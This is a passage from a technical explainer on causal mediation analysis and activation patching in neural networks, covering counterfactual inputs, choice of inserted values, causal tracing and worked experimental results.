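In a standard transformer, the residual stream at every position after any one layer is such a set. Replacing it at a single position is usually not enough. In the Colosseum example, inserting the layer 20 vector from "Tower" changed the prediction to "Paris", but attention heads in earlier layers had already copied information about the landmark to later words, so the other probabilities could still differ from those of the Eiffel Tower run. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing the residual stream after layer 20 at every position would reproduce all the probabilities.

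Changing the input can affect the output through paths that bypass the attention weights. When Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and replaced the weights of all heads together, a direct effect remained. They suggest that the vector for "he" may itself make "was caring" less likely, regardless of which earlier words the heads attend to. But the indirect effect through attention was larger than the direct effect in every version of GPT-2 except the smallest.

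Even if the two outputs match, some paths may bypass the replaced features. The effects of those paths may cancel out on that pair of inputs, or the paths may carry nothing relevant to it.

### What each intervention can answer

A user could type an edited prompt, so the model's response to it shows how the model would behave in use. Editing the prompt also requires no access to the model's internals. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as in the two adding networks described earlier. Only replacing a feature's value can distinguish those networks.

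Replacing a feature's value can identify the mechanism, but it does not predict how the model will behave in use, because no user can set one neuron to its value on "man" while the rest of the network processes "nurse". The indirect effect measures how much that neuron could contribute under those conditions. To measure how much the model's behaviour changes overall, the researcher still needs to run the model on the edited input.

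Some researchers use terms from mediation analysis for experiments that change only a network's inputs. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) defines direct and total effects in terms of input features and treats the hidden layers as a single function. Its example is a model that predicts body mass index from inputs such as how many dogs a person owns and how many miles they run. Owning a dog may lead someone to run more miles. If we change only the number of dogs, we measure a direct effect. If we also change the miles to what that person would run with a dog, we measure the total effect.

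The mediator here is another fact about the person, and in an ordinary network one input cannot change another, so Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) add trainable connections between the inputs in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*. Their indirect effects describe how facts about the world influence one another and then the prediction, whereas activation patching measures how effects travel through the network once all its inputs are set.

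### What a replacement inherits and what it adds

The treatment value M1 comes from a run on the edited input, so it can reflect any difference between the two inputs. Changing "nurse" to "man" changes the gender but also removes the occupation. A neuron that responds to occupations would have a different value on the two prompts, and replacing that value might change the prediction for reasons largely unrelated to gender. This ambiguity remains even when the effect is measured for a single neuron, and resolving it requires prompts that differ only in gender.

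Replacement can also put the network into a state that no input produces, which editing the input cannot do. In the earlier ReLU example, the run Y(0, M1) combines a feature value of 2 with a bypass value of 0, although on any real input the feature is twice the bypass. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), a paper on testing explanations of text classifiers, warns that interventions can create both implausible inputs and implausible network states unless researchers control them carefully. An unrealistic edit therefore has a similar weakness, but the network still processes it in the ordinary way from the first layer.

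### Measuring the effect of a concept through the input

Researchers often want to know the effect of a concept, such as the presence of a car in a photograph, that doesn't correspond to any single word or pixel. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define this effect for an image classifier *f* and a concept *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0):

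CaCE = E[*f*(image) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(image) | do(*C* = 0)]

E is the average over images. The *do* operation applies to the process that creates the image, and the classifier then runs normally. CaCE is therefore an average total effect. Its definition assumes that we can change one concept without changing the others, which fails if two concepts exclude each other.

The *do* operation is used to separate causes from correlations. If photographs of bicycles usually contain cars, a classifier's score for "bicycle" will be higher on images with cars, even if removing the cars would not change the score. Goyal and colleagues tested this with images of a single bar, which a classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did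 not change its prediction. TCAV, a method that measures a network's sensitivity to a concept's direction in its internal activations, nevertheless gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

It is easy to recolour a bar in an image, but hard to change a male doctor into a female doctor with the same clothes and posture. Goyal and colleagues approximated such edits with a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images into short codes and generates images from them. One version generates two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without. The other infers the code of a real image and generates its counterpart with the concept reversed. They checked both versions on images they could also edit exactly, which were the bars and photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in.

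| Images | Frequency of the colour or object in each class | True CaCE | Two generated images | Real image and generated counterpart | Difference in averages, no intervention | TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
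| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Generating both images gave estimates close to the true effect, while starting from a real image gave about half the true effect when the correlation was strong. Either version may fail elsewhere, because the autoencoder learns from the same biased data and may add a car whenever it generates a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues recommend checking that the class label itself has a large effect and that a random dummy concept has almost none, but they point out that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

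#### Edits written by people

Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write the edits instead of using a generator. The workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and the rest the same. The resulting dataset, CEBaB, contains 15,089 texts. Five other workers checked each edit, and the majority agreed with its intended label in 99% of cases. Five workers also rated each full text from one to five stars.

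For one pair of texts, the individual concept effect is simply the model's output on one minus its output on the other. Averaging over pairs gives CaCE. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star ratings and compared its responses with those of the human raters when an aspect changed from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
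| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The paper describes the edits' effects on BERT and on people as well aligned. BERT matches people closely on food and noise but reacts more strongly than they do to service and ambiance. Editing the input reveals these stronger reactions but doesn't show which part of BERT produces them.

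CEBaB's main purpose was to test explanation methods against measured effects. Abraham and colleagues evaluated six, several of which use the model's internal representations. A simple baseline performed best overall. It finds a different, unedited review with the labels the edited review would have, then compares the model's outputs on the original review and the one it found. Only two of the six methods matched the best result on any of the three error measures. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the baseline received the direction of the change and predicted labels for every aspect, while most of the other methods had less information. Even so, access to a model's internals did not guarantee a good estimate of how it responds to a change in the world.

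Later work used approximate counterfactual texts for training as well as testing. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes a second model trained to imitate the original model's outputs on both unedited and edited texts. The paper also argues that the fundamental problem of causal inference still applies to networks, although Vig and colleagues say that their method escapes it. The two papers define the treatment differently. If the treatment is replacing one word with another, we can run both prompts and observe both outcomes. But if it is a worse meal, we can't observe the review that the same customer would have written, and a crowdworker's edit is only an informed guess at it.

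### Counterfactual representations without an edited text

If the counterfactual text is difficult to write, researchers can instead construct an internal representation that lacks the concept. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) does this by further training a language model such as BERT until an auxiliary classifier can no longer predict the chosen concept from the model's representation. Other training tasks preserve information about concepts that tend to occur with the chosen one. The estimated effect is the output based on the new representation minus the original model's output on the same text.

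This resembles a replacement, but the value comes from a network with different weights rather than from another input, and it is then passed to a newly trained classifier. The difference between the two outputs may therefore reflect the retraining as well as the missing concept. The method is also limited to removing concepts, so it can estimate what happens if a review stops mentioning the food, but not what happens if the review's description of the food changes from good to bad.

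CEBaB offers some evidence that the retraining matters. Iterative nullspace projection, another method that only removes concepts, finds the directions from which a linear classifier can predict the concept and deletes them from the original model's representation. It tied with the best method at predicting the direction of effects, while CausaLM did worse. Abraham and colleagues suggest that this method and their baseline may have succeeded because both are closely connected to the original model.

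Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, connect concept effects directly to mediation analysis. They freeze a trained network and add new layers that convert its last internal state into one vector per concept. A final component computes the output from these vectors alone. Every path from the input to the output therefore passes through the concept vectors, and the input's direct effect on the output is zero by construction.

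The researchers use *interventional* mediation analysis. An interventional effect uses a mediator value drawn from those typical under the other condition, so unlike a natural indirect effect, it doesn't need an edited version of each input. During training, a separate model supplies these values, and a penalty applies when concepts labelled absent influence the output. For evaluation, they take concept vectors from similar test inputs with different labels, swap them in different orders and average the resulting changes in the output.

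A model can identify the right concepts without basing its output on them. In a flight-control task, the concepts describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "climb" or "lead pursuit". An earlier system identified them with 91.2% and 98.2% accuracy on the two groups of labels, but the concepts that were present accounted for only 50.0% of the measured effect. In a later system of the same kind, they accounted for 94.5%, or 88.1% without the extra training penalties.

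Most of the improvement over the earlier system came from the architecture, and the result depends on good labels. In a separate set of tests, making 10% of the labels wrong reduced the share carried by present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6% but hardly changed the accuracy of the concept predictions. The effects are also those of the added layers, not the original network. In a driving task, the new system's error in predicting the target actions was 0.0419, against 0.0015 for the earlier one, though both completed the course. Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to the effect of concept vectors on the output, so their results do not show what would happen if the scene itself changed.

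### Counterfactuals when the output is sampled

In all the experiments so far, the outcome is a number that the network computes deterministically. But language models usually generate text by sampling, so the same prompt can produce different words each time. If we replace a feature, sample a new text and compare it with the old one, part of the difference is due to chance.

In the strict sense, the counterfactual of a particular text is the text that would have appeared if the feature had been different and all the random draws had been the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) makes this precise with the Gumbel-max trick. To sample a word, we add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each word's score and choose the word with the highest sum. This selects each word with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. The scores and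 the noise together determine the text, and we can change the scores while keeping the noise the same.

Suppose the model can output only two words, "she" with a score of 2 and "he" with a score of 0, and a replacement lowers the score of "she" to 1. If the noise added to the scores is 0.1 for "she" and 1.5 for "he", the sums before the replacement are 2.1 and 1.5, so the model outputs "she". After the replacement they are 1.1 and 1.5, so the model outputs "he" with the same noise.

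The replacement lowers the probability of "she" from 88% to 73%. With shared noise, the word changes in 15% of cases, which matches the drop in probability. With fresh noise, the two runs differ in 32% of cases, and two runs of the unaltered model differ in 21%. Comparing texts sampled with fresh noise would therefore greatly overstate how often the replacement changes the word.

For a text that already exists, the researcher usually doesn't know the noise and has to infer it. If the model wrote "she" in this example, the noise for "he" cannot have exceeded the noise for "she" by more than 2. Drawing noise values that satisfy this condition gives "he" as the counterfactual word 17% of the time. Many values satisfy it, so one text can have several possible counterfactuals. With three or more possible words, the answer can also depend on the sampling procedure, because different procedures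 can give the same probabilities but link the two runs differently.

Many earlier studies avoided the randomness of sampling by always choosing the highest-scoring word after an intervention. This shows which words the model scores highest, but not how a particular text it sampled would have changed. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies noise recovery to student writing, using a language model as a stand-in for the student's writing process. The recovered noise can be used to control how closely a new text resembles the original. These random draws are part of a model of the student, and nobody can check them against the actual process.

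### A study that uses both interventions

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) combine an input edit with activation patching in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. The edited prompt added a sentence in which the user says they think the author is in the wrong but asks for the model's view.

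The edit alone showed that the suggestion affects behaviour. Agreement with the dataset's community judgements fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. These drops could understate how many answers changed, because the suggestion would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that explicitly mentioned the suggestion, though it may have missed some.

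To follow the effect through a long answer, Im and colleagues had the model process the same finished response after each prompt, and compared the two sets of next-word probabilities at every word. Like shared Gumbel noise, this avoids random differences between samples, but it keeps the text fixed, while shared noise allows the later text to change. The comparison therefore excludes any influence the suggestion has by changing an early word that then affects the rest of the answer. In mediation terms, the earlier words are mediators held at a chosen value, and the measured effect is a controlled direct effect.

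The researchers then trained a small module to edit the model's internal state so that its output probabilities under one prompt would match those under the other. They measured how much of the original difference the edits removed using KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. For DeepSeek, a module trained to match the output probabilities removed 47.8% of the difference, while one trained to match the internal activations removed 20.4%. For Gemma, matching the activations could increase the difference, which shows that an internal state can move closer to the one an edited prompt produces while the output moves further from that prompt's output.

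The module's most influential edits were often in the final question or at "filler" positions (spaces, line breaks and punctuation). This only suggested that those positions matter in the original model, because the module computes its own edits and the original model may work differently. Im and colleagues tested this by replacing the original model's activations at those positions with the values it produced under the other prompt. Replacing both the question and filler positions removed 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across the tests, replacing activations at the chosen positions removed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the difference as replacing them at the same number of random positions.

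The study describes these positions as carrying a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, but replacing their values left more than four fifths of the difference. Probably one reason is that the suggestion can still affect the output through other paths. Its own words appear in only one of the two prompts, so there are no matching values to replace theirs with, and later layers can still read them directly. The study covers one kind of suggestion on one dataset, and the same positions may matter less for other edits.

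## Choosing the two inputs and the value to insert

Replacing a feature's value can only have an effect if the value differs between the two inputs. If M1 equals M0, both indirect effects are exactly zero, even if the network could not do the task without the feature. The choice of inputs therefore determines which parts of the network an experiment can detect.

In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the first prompt is "The Colosseum is in". If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", the experiment finds features that represent the landmark. If it is "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same and the experiment finds features that represent the language. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal the features that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the model answer with a country, because these have the same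 value on both prompts.

Changing the second prompt can completely change the result. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) altered multiple-choice questions by swapping either the letters of the correct option and another option or the two options' contents. In both cases, they took the vectors that the model computes at the end of these two options in the original prompt and inserted each one at the option with the same letter in the altered prompt. They measured how much of the original answer's lost score this restored.

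| Model | Letters exchanged | Contents exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 94% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72% | 91% |

A reader who saw only the first column might conclude that these vectors almost fully determine Llama's answer, but the results in the second column suggest that they hardly matter. Wong and colleagues note that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task", a point they credit to earlier work by Miller and colleagues.

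### Building a pair of prompts

The safest pair differs in one respect. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, starts from "The number of a's in apple is" and alters it in three ways:

| Altered prompt | Correct count | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number of a's in ada is | 2 | the word |
| The number of p's in apple is | 2 | the letter |
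| The number of p's in ada is | 0 | both |

A feature that stores only the letter to be counted has the same value on the original prompt and the first altered prompt, so only the other two altered prompts can reveal it. The third reveals features for the word and features for the letter, but we can't use it to distinguish them.

The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions, because a replacement usually copies a vector from a position in one run to the same position in the other. If one prompt has an extra token near the start, every later vector is copied to the wrong word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, collected 145 pairs of factual prompts that meet this condition. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" both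 have 11 tokens in GPT-2.

This requirement limits what researchers can study. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models cope with damaged text, applies activation patching only to replaced and misspelled words, because deleting words or adding distracting ones changes the token count. Im and colleagues used two prompts of different lengths, so they matched positions within the finished response that followed both.

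Before replacing anything, it is worth checking that the model's behavior differs between the two prompts as expected. If the model can't do the task on the first prompt, there is no successful mechanism to find. In their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda discarded every prompt on which the model's top answer was wrong. Another precaution, described in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), is to list the same five possible answers in both prompts. The model then has to choose among them, so a difference in its next word is more likely to reflect a different answer than different phrasing.

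Both prompts should be natural, so that the network processes them as it processes ordinary text. Swapping one landmark or name for another usually keeps the prompt natural.

How narrow the contrast should be depends on the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration because these help show what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed mechanism, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the mechanism is supposed to process. The researcher can then replace the values of all components outside the mechanism and check that the behaviour persists.

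### The indirect object identification task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced a task that many later studies use to test interpretability methods. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

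GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the repeated name on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The average gap between the two scores, known as the logit difference, was 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. This figure may be lower because a prompt counts as a failure whenever any other word scores highest, not just the repeated name. A researcher who needs the model to succeed should therefore decide what counts as success and check that the model achieves it on the actual prompts.

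Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does most of the work. Three kinds of head correspond to the steps of the procedure:

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John" and detect that the name has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads pay less attention to "John". The S stands for the subject of the sentence.
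- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

The circuit also includes negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

#### Swapped names and unrelated names

Researchers usually alter the prompt either by swapping its two names or by using three unrelated names. A swap can apply to the last name only or to the whole sentence, and the two versions vary different information:

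| Altered prompt | Answer | What differs from the original | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | the answer and its position in the sentence | the first clause, and the fact that a name is repeated |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | the answer, but not its position | the fact that a name is repeated |
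| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | none | every name, and whether any name is repeated | the grammar, and the fact that a name should come next |

A feature that records only that *some* name is repeated has the same value on the original prompt and both swapped versions. Using unrelated names can reveal such a feature, but it changes so much at once that the result doesn't show whether a feature carries a particular name, its position or the repetition. Wang and colleagues used unrelated names because they wanted to remove all the information that helps with the task.

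Zhang and Nanda found that how they altered a prompt affected which attention heads they detected. They altered 500 prompts in two ways and restored the original output of one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced both names in the first clause with unrelated ones and kept the later "John", they detected all three name movers, both negative name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads.

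The roles of the heads in the circuit probably explain the difference. After the first change, both names are still in the prompt, so restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect the name movers to "Mary". After the second change, "Mary" is missing from the prompt, so redirecting the name movers can't recover it. Restoring a name mover's output can, because that output already contains the copied name. Zhang and Nanda recommend changing different words in turn where the task allows it.

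The circuit also suggests an exception to the rule that the two prompts should produce different behaviour. Suppose we reverse only the order of the names in the first clause, giving "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary", so the total effect should be close to zero. But if a feature encodes the position of the right name, its value on this prompt means "second". Inserting that value into the original run, where "John" is second, would favour "John", so the feature can have a large indirect effect even when the total effect is small.

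Results don't always depend this strongly on the treatment. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how a protein model detects repeats, compares four ways of altering protein sequences. The choice changed the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they implemented. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the benchmark *MIB* (2025) fixes the altered input for each original input to keep results comparable between methods.

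### What each inserted value measures

The value to insert can come from the paired input or a random input, or it can be an average, zero or some other constant. A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on the baseline and 12 on the treatment, and the output is the feature's value minus 10, so the treatment run normally outputs 2. Suppose also that half of the dataset resembles the baseline and half resembles the treatment.

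| Value inserted into the treatment run | Feature | Output | Drop in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the paired baseline | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| From a random input | 10 or 12 | 0 or 2 | 1 on average |
| Dataset mean | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 12 |

**Paired input.** The drop of 2 is the total indirect effect. Inserting the paired value measures how much of the effect of this particular change in the input passes through the feature. Only this choice gives the natural effects of the chosen treatment. It can't measure what the feature contributes equally on both inputs.

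**Random input.** Resampling draws the second input independently of the first. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes this from using a chosen counterfactual. The result is still formally a natural effect, but the treatment is replacing the whole prompt with a random one. Averaged over many draws, the effect measures how much the output depends on any information the feature carries about the current input. It can't identify which property of the input matters, and draws that happen to share the relevant property with the current input reduce the average.

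Replacing a feature's value with its mean over a reference dataset removes the information that varies within that dataset and keeps what is constant. This measures how much the output depends on the feature's departure from its average. The result depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues point out that an average over ordinary prompts for their task would preserve the fact that a name is repeated, so they averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same position could hold a subject in one template and a verb in another.

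The mean may be a value that the feature never takes. If the output in the example were (*m* − 11)², where *m* is the feature's value, both real inputs would give 1 but the mean would give 0. Inserting the mean would then change the output even though the treatment has no effect.

**Inserting zero** shows what happens when a component's output is deleted, which is useful to someone who plans to delete it, but zero is often an arbitrary value for the rest of the network. In the example, 10 of the 12 units of damage come from removing a constant that the two inputs share. Wang and colleagues suggest that later components may rely on such constants, and they found that zeroing gave noisy results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that when its method inserted zeros instead of means, it had to keep more components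 for the reduced model to perform well.

Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with a **learned constant**, starting from the mean and adjusting it to minimise the model's error on the task. This measures how well the model can do when the component provides no information about the input but otherwise causes as little damage as possible. The learned constant doesn't correspond to any change in the input, so this method can't give a natural effect.

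### Causal tracing

Noise is another way to remove information. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, has three runs:

1. The model processes an intact prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save its activations.
2. The model processes the same prompt with random noise added to the initial vectors of "The Space Needle". It usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
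3. The model repeats the noisy run with one activation restored from the intact run. If the answer recovers, that activation carried information that helps to produce it.

If the noisy run is the baseline and the intact run is the treatment, the third run is Y(0, M1), so the recovery is a pure indirect effect. However, the treatment here is the removal of noise, and the baseline doesn't correspond to any text. The experiment can show which activations restore the fact after noise has corrupted the name, but not which property of the name they carry, because the noise damages everything at once, including the information that the Space Needle is a building.

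Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's initial word vectors. It reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, in the middle layers, recovered 8.7 points on average. When they restored groups of ten neighbouring layers at this position, MLPs recovered 6.6 points and attention recovered 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts when the model processes the end of a name.

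Three variations of the noise gave similar patterns: uniform noise, noise matched to the distribution of real word vectors, and noise on an additional token. A fourth, noise of only one standard deviation, had too small a total effect to reveal much. All these tests used noise, so they couldn't show whether the pattern would hold if another real name replaced the Space Needle.

### Noise compared with token swaps

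Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps by repeating the factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with their 145 matched pairs. They damaged each prompt either by adding noise or by swapping in the other prompt's subject, then restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but much more weakly with swaps. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

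In the indirect object task, they either added noise to the second "John" or changed it to "Mary". When they measured the logit difference, both methods detected the same heads, except that noise detected one extra. The methods disagreed more when they measured the probability of the correct name. Noise then missed two heads that swaps detected and found three others. One of these, a duplicate token head in the first layer, appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

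Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise not only removes information but also disrupts the network's normal operation. Their evidence comes from the name movers, which give "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention on intact prompts. After a swap, they work normally and attend to the new answer. With noise, they give 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it with noise.

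They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. The two methods also remove different information, which could explain part of the gap in factual recall. A swap replaces one landmark with another, so it preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, whereas noise can remove that too.

Their other experiments give no simple rule about which method locates effects more sharply:

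- In addition and subtraction with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, swaps concentrated the effects up to four times *more* sharply than noise. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.
- Another task asks GPT-2 small to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint. That holds for some outcome measures, but by logit difference each method found five helpful heads, and three of them were the same.

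They recommend swaps whenever a suitable replacement exists, and noise only when none does. None of their models had more than six billion parameters, so the exact results are now mainly of historical interest.

Later work has largely supported the recommendation, though on narrower evidence. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compares the two methods and prefers swaps because a swapped prompt has a definite alternative answer, while the effect of noise is uncontrolled. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) extends the idea to models that process images. For example, it replaces a picture of a face with one showing an opposing emotion instead of adding noise to the picture. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, but *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant text misleads models, still uses noise with three times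 the standard deviation.

### Confounded contrasts

Some behaviours don't have a natural minimal pair. To study toxic language, for example, a researcher may compare prompts that produce toxic responses with prompts that don't. If the first group contains more prompts about politics, a feature that tracks politics will also differ between the groups and may be mistaken for a toxicity feature.

Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts about politics, 80 of which produce toxic responses, and 100 about sport, 20 of which do. A neuron has the value 1 on every politics prompt and 0 on every sport prompt. Its average is 0.8 on the prompts that produce toxic responses and 0.2 on the rest, even though it doesn't distinguish toxic from harmless responses within either topic.

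Weighting the prompts can correct this. Each prompt's weight is its group's share of all prompts divided by its group's share of prompts on the same topic. A toxic prompt about politics gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and a toxic prompt about sport gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The 80 political prompts and the 20 sport prompts in the toxic group each have a total weight of 50, so the neuron's weighted average is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the harmless group, so the spurious difference disappears.

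*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) applies a more general version of this correction to mediation analysis. The treatment is the prompt, represented as a vector, and the mediator is the output of an MLP. The method weights ordinary runs so that the topic is uncorrelated with the prompt, while keeping the weights as even as possible. It then estimates each MLP's indirect effect from the weighted runs, without replacing any activations.

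They tested Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini and used GPT-4 to label the responses. Only 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic. Across three prompt topics, the rates ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini. After the correction, responsibility for toxicity was spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz.

Fotouhi and colleagues' result is preliminary. They present it as curves without quantifying the change, and they leave testing whether disabling the identified MLPs reduces toxicity to future work. Their method also assumes that any prompt could occur with any combination of topic and activation. This assumption may fail because the prompt determines the activation in a network. They compress the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions to make the assumption more likely to hold. Activation patching doesn't need the assumption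 because it creates the missing combinations directly.

Fotouhi and colleagues criticise activation patching for ignoring the topic. This criticism applies to pairs that differ in topic, which a researcher can avoid by pairing each toxic prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. Other differences between the groups, such as format, need the same care. *CircuitSteer* (2026), a study of steering, selects features by comparing prompts that show a behaviour with prompts that don't. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the target prompts were multiple-choice questions. When ordinary text from Wikipedia or the web replaced the matched comparison prompts, the method could no longer isolate features specific to sycophancy, and steering with the features it selected had no effect.

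## Choosing the feature and writing in its new value

After choosing the two inputs, a researcher can replace the feature's value in a few steps. Suppose the feature is the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

1. Run the network on the treatment input and store the vector h1 at that layer and position.
2. Run the network on the baseline input and record the output, Y(0, M0).
3. Run the baseline input again. When the forward pass reaches the chosen layer, overwrite the vector h0 at the chosen position with h1.
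4. Let the network recompute everything that depends on the new vector.
5. Record the output, Y(0, M1). Subtracting Y(0, M0) gives the pure indirect effect.

Swapping the two inputs in these steps gives Y(1, M0) instead.

Each replacement tests only one layer and position, so researchers repeat it across layers, positions and prompt pairs, and plot how the output varies with the layer, as Lincroft and colleagues note. Testing every layer and position in a 32-layer model with an 11-token prompt takes 352 runs per prompt pair, which is why many researchers use the gradient shortcuts described in the next section.

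The same layer number can refer to different vectors in different papers. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), layer 20 means the vector that leaves block 20, counting from zero, while *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) replaces the vector that enters a layer. Token positions can also differ between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how models write rhyming couplets, replaces the vector at the last word of a line. That word is one token before the line break in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but two tokens before it in Gemma-3, which splits the comma differently.

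### When the model generates several tokens

The steps above measure the effect on a single prediction, but many behaviours only show up over a sentence or more. To study these, a researcher can replace a vector in the prompt with one from another prompt, let the model write freely, and score some property of the text. *Where's the Plan?* does this with rhyme. The replacement succeeds if the model's second line rhymes with the first line of the other prompt instead of the first line of the original. In some models, the last word of the first line controls the rhyme in earlier layers, and the line break controls it in later ones. In others, the last word has more influence than the line break at every layer.

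The replacement can also happen during generation. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compares two runs on the same prompt, one that produced a correct answer and one that produced a false one. It replaces the vector at the newest token of one run with the vector from the same step of the other, then lets generation continue. The treatment is the difference in the words the model has sampled, since the runs differ in nothing else. Two control conditions test whether a correct-looking vector from elsewhere, or any changed vector, has the same effect.

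Free generation also lets every changed word affect the words after it. Researchers can exclude those later effects by giving both runs the same continuation, as Im and colleagues did. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* uses a shared continuation of six tokens and measures

mediation = 1 − J(patched) / J(base),

where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. If the replacement reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.10, the mediation is 0.75. The paper limits the result to values between 0 and 1, so a replacement that widens the gap scores 0. It also reports the maximum over many layers and positions, which can show that a strong route exists somewhere but not that a typical layer carries much of the effect.

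Generation code usually caches the attention vectors from earlier positions so the model can use them when processing later tokens. The replacement must happen before the model computes the cache entries that depend on it, or the model will use the old values for later tokens. Without a cache, the model reprocesses the whole text for every new token, so the researcher has to repeat the replacement each time.

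### From whole vectors to single directions

Researchers can replace much less than a whole vector. The table gives the new state of the residual stream for each kind of feature, where h0 is the vector from the baseline run and h1 is the vector from the treatment run.

| Feature | New state |
| --- | --- |
| Whole residual vector | h1 |
| Output *a* of an attention head or MLP | h0 + (a1 − a0) |
| Neuron *k* | h0, with its *k*-th number taken from h1 |
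| Direction v of length 1 | h0 + (v·h1 − v·h0)v |
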